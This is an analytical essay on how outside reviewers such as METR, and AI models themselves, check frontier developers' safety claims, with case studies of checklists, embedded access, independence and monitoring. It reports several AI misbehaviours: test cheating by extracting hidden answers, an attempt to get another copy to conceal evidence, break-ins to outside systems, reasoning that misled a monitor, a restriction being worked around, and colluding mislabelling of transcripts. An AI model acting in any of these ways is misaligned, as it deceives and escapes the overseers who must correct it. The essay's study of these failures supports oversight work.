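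An earlier draft of METR's review recorded 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version has 9 and 3. The drop shows that Anthropic responded to criticism, but it doesn't measure what the checklist achieved. Some issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more of the old ones than the totals suggest. Many of the issues were objections to Anthropic's reasoning. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 was tricked by hidden instructions as a sign that it was unreliable at complex work. METR thought the two were largely unrelated, an objection that confirming facts would not have raised.

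METR had to take some of what it learned on trust. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of AI misbehaviour, but decided the examples didn't match what the monitors were meant to detect. A developer that wanted to deceive METR could probably have done so.

### From one model to a whole company

METR kept changing the instrument over the following year, along with how much of it outsiders could see.

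| Review | Form of the questions | What METR published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Checklist | A summary, with some wording removed |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Checklist, follow-up questions and one interview | The assumptions, but not Anthropic's answers |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Checklist | Its assumptions beside a summary of OpenAI's answers |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Questionnaire about each company | Non-public information that the companies had approved |
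| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Updated answers to that questionnaire | A statement that OpenAI had supplied them |

The report on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the most useful to an outsider, who can compare each assumption with the answer. Some of the answers are narrower than the assumptions. METR assumed that training had given the model no incentive to hide relevant information. OpenAI asserted only that there had been no *direct* pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, which does not rule out indirect pressure. Another entry covers the reasoning of GPT-5 rather than the newer model. That may be shorthand, but it is worth asking whether the text was left over from an earlier review. The entry on the assumptions behind METR's forecast records only that OpenAI shared confidential information about them.

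METR said that it had not independently verified these answers and was assuming they were true. It did partly test one of them, OpenAI's statement that METR knew of any technique that drastically improved the model's performance. When METR tried the model with OpenAI's Codex software, the model seemed to do worse than with METR's usual set-up.

A checklist for one model can't cover much of what happens inside a company, where staff may use a more capable model that the public has never seen. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said it planned to assess each company as a whole instead. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the first attempt, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR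 concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

METR also drew on an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, instead of asking the company about them. The exercise found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in autumn 2026, with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, also found vulnerabilities. Before those tests, either company could have truthfully confirmed that its monitors were running and that it knew of no such flaws.

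The developer's word matters more as an outside reviewer's own tests become less reliable, as METR's had by June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's tests, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The length of task that the model could complete half the time was about 11 hours if METR counted every cheat as a failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, and it relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

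OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, but said that a future model with far fewer could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A rubric that awarded points for a low number of incidents could therefore give the more dangerous model a higher score. METR doesn't think a traditional evaluation before release can determine whether a model has done this, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

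### Reviewers inside the company

METR has since gained more of that access at one company, Anthropic. On 15 October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun working with access like an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

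Access to the company could remedy the main weakness of the assurance checklist. A reviewer inside the company may be able to look up how staff trained a model, and can talk to more than one of them. But access isn't enough by itself. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic used a similar right extensively in November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information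 that could help other AI developers move faster.

The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But readers can't reassess missing evidence from a description of it, and METR has acknowledged that redactions make the public depend on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

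For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, anyone can compare METR's assumptions with OpenAI's answers and notice a gap, although the answers are brief and nobody verified them. The team at Anthropic can see far more, but outsiders have to take its word for much of what it finds. Deeper access gives experts better grounds for their judgment but makes that judgment harder for others to check.

### Is METR independent enough?

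METR's agreements have often given companies influence over what it publishes. OpenAI had to approve METR's posts about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and it didn't change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol in response to the review. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

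The companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no approval rights over it, but they could withdraw from the project without anyone outside knowing. METR admits that wanting to keep good working relationships affected the project's design and some of its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and is unusually candid about these choices, but a reader still can't tell how different the report would have been without them.

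Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to act as a check on it. The essay responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

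The financial evidence is mixed. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and says it rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept extensive free access to their models. An evaluator needs access to a model to test it, but METR also uses this access for its own research and engineering, so it would lose something valuable if it fell out with the companies. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding, through other organisations, to a funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that one $10 million grant was meant for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

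METR tells the press it has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. METR can hire more, since it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But six people can examine only a small part of what Anthropic does, so somebody has to choose which part.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic's August 2026 report show that it can disagree with the company, although it agreed that the risk was low. METR has not yet had to tell the public that a model Anthropic wants to release is too dangerous, which would be a harder test of its independence.

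Gyges is most convincing about authority. Banks can't opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop a release or compel a company to hand over documents. METR warned readers not to treat its review of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, and in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude. By comparing the arrangement to bank supervision, Amodei claims more for it than METR does.

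Another critic argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that outside evaluations take the burden of proof off AI companies. The assurance checklist returns a little of that burden by making the developer commit to specific statements. But the developer still doesn't have to prove much when METR assumes that unverified statements are true.

### A profession of auditors

Brundage and colleagues had already proposed a remedy for some of these problems in January 2026. They want a profession of independent auditors, both commercial and non-profit, who would use non-public evidence to verify developers' safety claims and would examine each company as a whole, including models it uses only internally.

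Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lower the level, the more auditors rely on what the company tells them. They place the best current practice at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The second level would require more access to non-public information. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

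A checklist belongs near the bottom of this scale if no one has verified the company's answers. Embedded access could support a higher level, but only if the reviewers use it to check those answers.

The proposal addresses many of Gyges's complaints about independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, in either direction. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

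An accreditation scheme would set standards for the auditors, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could discipline them, including by withdrawing their accreditation. The model for this non-profit is the American body that oversees the accounting firms that audit public companies. A government would approve the non-profit's standards.

Those powers would apply to auditors, not to AI developers. To get developers to take part, Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of government contracts and clarifying how insurance covers AI risks. Both could be strong incentives, but a developer that didn't need the contract or the insurance could still refuse. Gyges's objection about authority would stand until a law required the audits. Three of the proposal's authors work at METR, and several others work at organisations that test or assess AI. They know the problems well, but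 some of their employers could gain from the work mandatory audits would create.

METR's assurance checklist could have a place in the kind of system Brundage and colleagues want, where each audit finding states the assumptions it depends on and lapses when one of them stops being true. The checklist already contains such assumptions. If a developer later started penalising a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, and had to report the change, it would be clear which conclusions to reconsider.

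Formal independence doesn't guarantee careful work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft, signed off the safety case without reading the reports. An accredited AI auditor could likewise file a completed checklist without checking the answers. The accreditation body could test for this by giving candidates a realistic set of developer answers, including one that is reassuring but wrong, and letting them ask for more evidence. Candidates would fail if they accepted a risk rating of "negligible" without asking how the developer knew.

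## Could an AI model do the checking?

A team of six reviewers can read only a small part of a company's records, but an AI model can apply the same long checklist to every document and transcript. This can be cheap, as Mamirov and colleagues showed when they automated the scoring of model documentation. Whether a company should rely on the results depends on what it uses the model to do.

| Job | Example question | How a person could check the answer |
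|---|---|---|
| Finding an item | Does the report give the sample size? | Look up the passage |
| Judging the evidence | Was the sample large enough to support the conclusion? | Compare the answer with those of several experts |
| Giving a verdict | Is the model's risk acceptable? | No reliable way, since a release that goes well doesn't prove the risk was low |

Mamirov and colleagues' system mostly did the finding, which helps explain why it couldn't separate companies that expert graders had placed far apart.

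### A checklist assistant for research papers

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, has authors answer 15 questions about each paper, such as whether it reports error bars, and justify their answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that checked these answers before authors submitted their papers. The tool gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the text of the paper and one question at a time, with the author's answer and justification. GPT-4 commented on each item and marked it as fine or needing improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

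Authors made 234 submissions to the tool, covering 184 papers. Of the 63 people who answered surveys both before and after using it, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something, though even more had expected it to be useful. The respondents were volunteers giving their own opinions, and nobody compared GPT-4's comments with an expert reviewer's.

The most common complaints in the 52 survey responses that described a problem were that the tool was inaccurate (20) or too strict (14). GPT-4 often flagged information as missing when it was already in the paper. It treated one author's thought experiment as a real experiment, and it treated another paper as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability". It also marked at least 8 of the 15 items as needing improvement in every submission, and 12 or more in over half of them, so an author would struggle to pick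 out the serious warnings.

Many authors planned to improve their checklist answers rather than their papers. Of the 35 who described their planned changes, 14 were going to add detail to their justifications, while 6 were going to add details about their experiments, data or computing.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether better justifications alone could satisfy the tool. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications over three rounds in response to the tool's comments, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The tool gave full marks to details GPT-4o had invented, including a description of computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder web address for the code.

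GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models. A better model would probably notice that the paper never mentioned the hardware. But if the author had put the same made-up claim in the paper, no model could have detected it without the computing records.

A language model also differs from the formulas that outperformed Meehl's clinicians, because it can give different answers to the same question. When authors resubmitted a paper without changing their answer or justification for an item, GPT-4 gave that item the same rating 81% of the time. Edits to the paper itself may explain some of the changed ratings.

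GPT-4 was better at finding errors than at judging quality in tests from Liu and Shah's *ReviewerGPT?* (2023). It found deliberately inserted errors in more than half of a set of short papers, according to Goldberg and colleagues, but did no better than chance at choosing the stronger of two abstracts. The abstract test used only ten pairs, so it could have missed a modest ability, although the researchers had made one abstract in each pair clearly stronger.

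### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic needed a model to search quickly enough for evaluation runs in which Claude had unintended internet access. The search eventually found the four break-ins into outside systems.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. That search missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which Anthropic came across only in August.

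The search that followed covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. A person who spent ten minutes on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 750 years to review them all.

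This search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

Anthropic found no other incidents of that severity, but its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee.

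Someone also has to think of running the search, and in this case Anthropic did so only after another company's mistake had shown people what to look for. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since added more thorough monitoring.

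People still have to read what the models flag. After Anthropic found that its biological filters had been off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. According to The Next Web, Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is a sensible division of labour, but the number of flags doesn't show how many harmful conversations Claude missed.

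A company with so few human readers has to filter out most false alarms, and it can lose real problems in the process. Mowshowitz reports that the people who monitor Claude's use inside Anthropic read about 50 flagged runs a week by hand. A second round of automated filtering cuts the false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Such losses matter much more if a model can learn which kinds of behaviour get through than if they are random, because random losses still leave a model that often misbehaves likely to get caught.

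### The monitor that believed the model

An AI reviewer may have the right transcript and still misread it. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught this. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught it, but one that examines models' reasoning afterwards missed it, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless.

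Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September they thought Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and that they should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Using human reviewers therefore doesn't remove the problem, though they can correct their mistakes if they keep investigating.

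One of Anthropic's experiments points to a partial remedy. Staff showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without its earlier reasoning or anything else that had come before. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

A company could apply this to safety documents by having a model assess the raw test records before it reads the developer's explanation. The same order might have helped at NeurIPS, because an invented justification would have been easier to spot if GPT-4 had first looked for hardware details in the paper and found none.

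Anthropic also has a Mythos model answer a broad questionnaire, similar to a rubric, about each training environment to identify those that might reward a model for seeking power. Mowshowitz thinks this is a good check but warns that it assumes each task works as it appears to. If a task is impossible to complete honestly, a model in training may learn to cheat in a way the Mythos model didn't predict.

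### Claude's review of the risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes about two pages on Claude's review of the misalignment section. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

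Claude began by pointing out its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some of the evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

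The leak matters because a model that has trained on a test may do well on it without behaving any better elsewhere. Mowshowitz, an outside reader, had a related worry that developers know what they will measure and so may end up improving the score rather than the model's behavior. But only someone with access to the redacted incident could have made the criticism about it, because an outsider couldn't tell how informative the incident was.

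Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time, but it released the report anyway. The review was therefore advice the company could set aside. Claude also disclosed that senior staff had argued for and against raising the risk level, which is useful context for a one-word rating.

The human reviewers saw much less. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication of their review, but it didn't redact anything, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work. They judged the report much more harshly than Claude did.

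The two assessments could both be right, because Claude was comparing the draft with what Anthropic knew, while METR was judging whether the argument supported its conclusion. The draft could include everything Anthropic knew and still not have enough evidence for its conclusion. Claude's task was closer to finding omissions than to judging the risk, so Anthropic's use of Claude isn't evidence that a model can replace the people who make that judgment.

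### When the reviewer shares the model's flaws

Mythos 5 was an awkward choice of reviewer because the report was largely about Mythos 5. Less than a month after the report, Anthropic published its fuller analysis of the break-ins, in which Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of the behaviours involved, including biased reasoning and recklessness. A model that explains away evidence while attacking a computer might do the same while reviewing a document. Running the review again with more copies of Mythos 5 wouldn't help much if they all made the same mistake.

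A model might also favour a particular result. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These case studies come from artificial scenarios, so they show that a model can do this but not how often it would in a real review.

When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in, the model was more willing to admit possible harm after staff told it that an outside observer wouldn't see its answers. Its answers were inconsistent in other ways too, so this may not reflect a settled wish to protect itself. But it is a reason to be cautious about a review that the model may expect Anthropic to publish.

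Human reviewers have interests too. Anthropic's staff want to release their models, and METR wants to keep its access to them. Claude criticised its developer, and Anthropic published the criticism. This counts in favour of the review, but a biased reviewer could also make a few modest criticisms and leave out the most serious one.

A company could instead use a different model as the reviewer. Anthropic already uses older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, to monitor newer ones. An older model may be less able to deceive people, but it may also miss more. It also comes from the same developer and may share some of the same training. Another company's model would probably share fewer of Claude's flaws, but Anthropic would have to let it read confidential records.

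It also helps to treat an AI reviewer's objections differently from its reassurances. When Claude reported that the data-exclusion mechanism had failed, staff could look up the failures regardless of why Claude mentioned them. If Claude had reported no problems, staff would have had to trust it or repeat the work. A company can therefore use an AI reviewer to raise objections well before it has grounds to trust the reviewer when it finds no problems.

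To find out how far to trust a clean result, company staff could make deliberate errors or omissions in some draft reports and count how many the reviewer finds. Goldberg and colleagues planted errors in some checklists while adjusting their tool. A capable model might recognise the test and work harder than usual, so staff should mix the altered drafts in with real ones.

For simple items, staff would know the right answers because they had made the changes. Testing whether a model can judge the quality of evidence would require experts. They would first have to settle their disagreements, as happened during the writing of STREAM.
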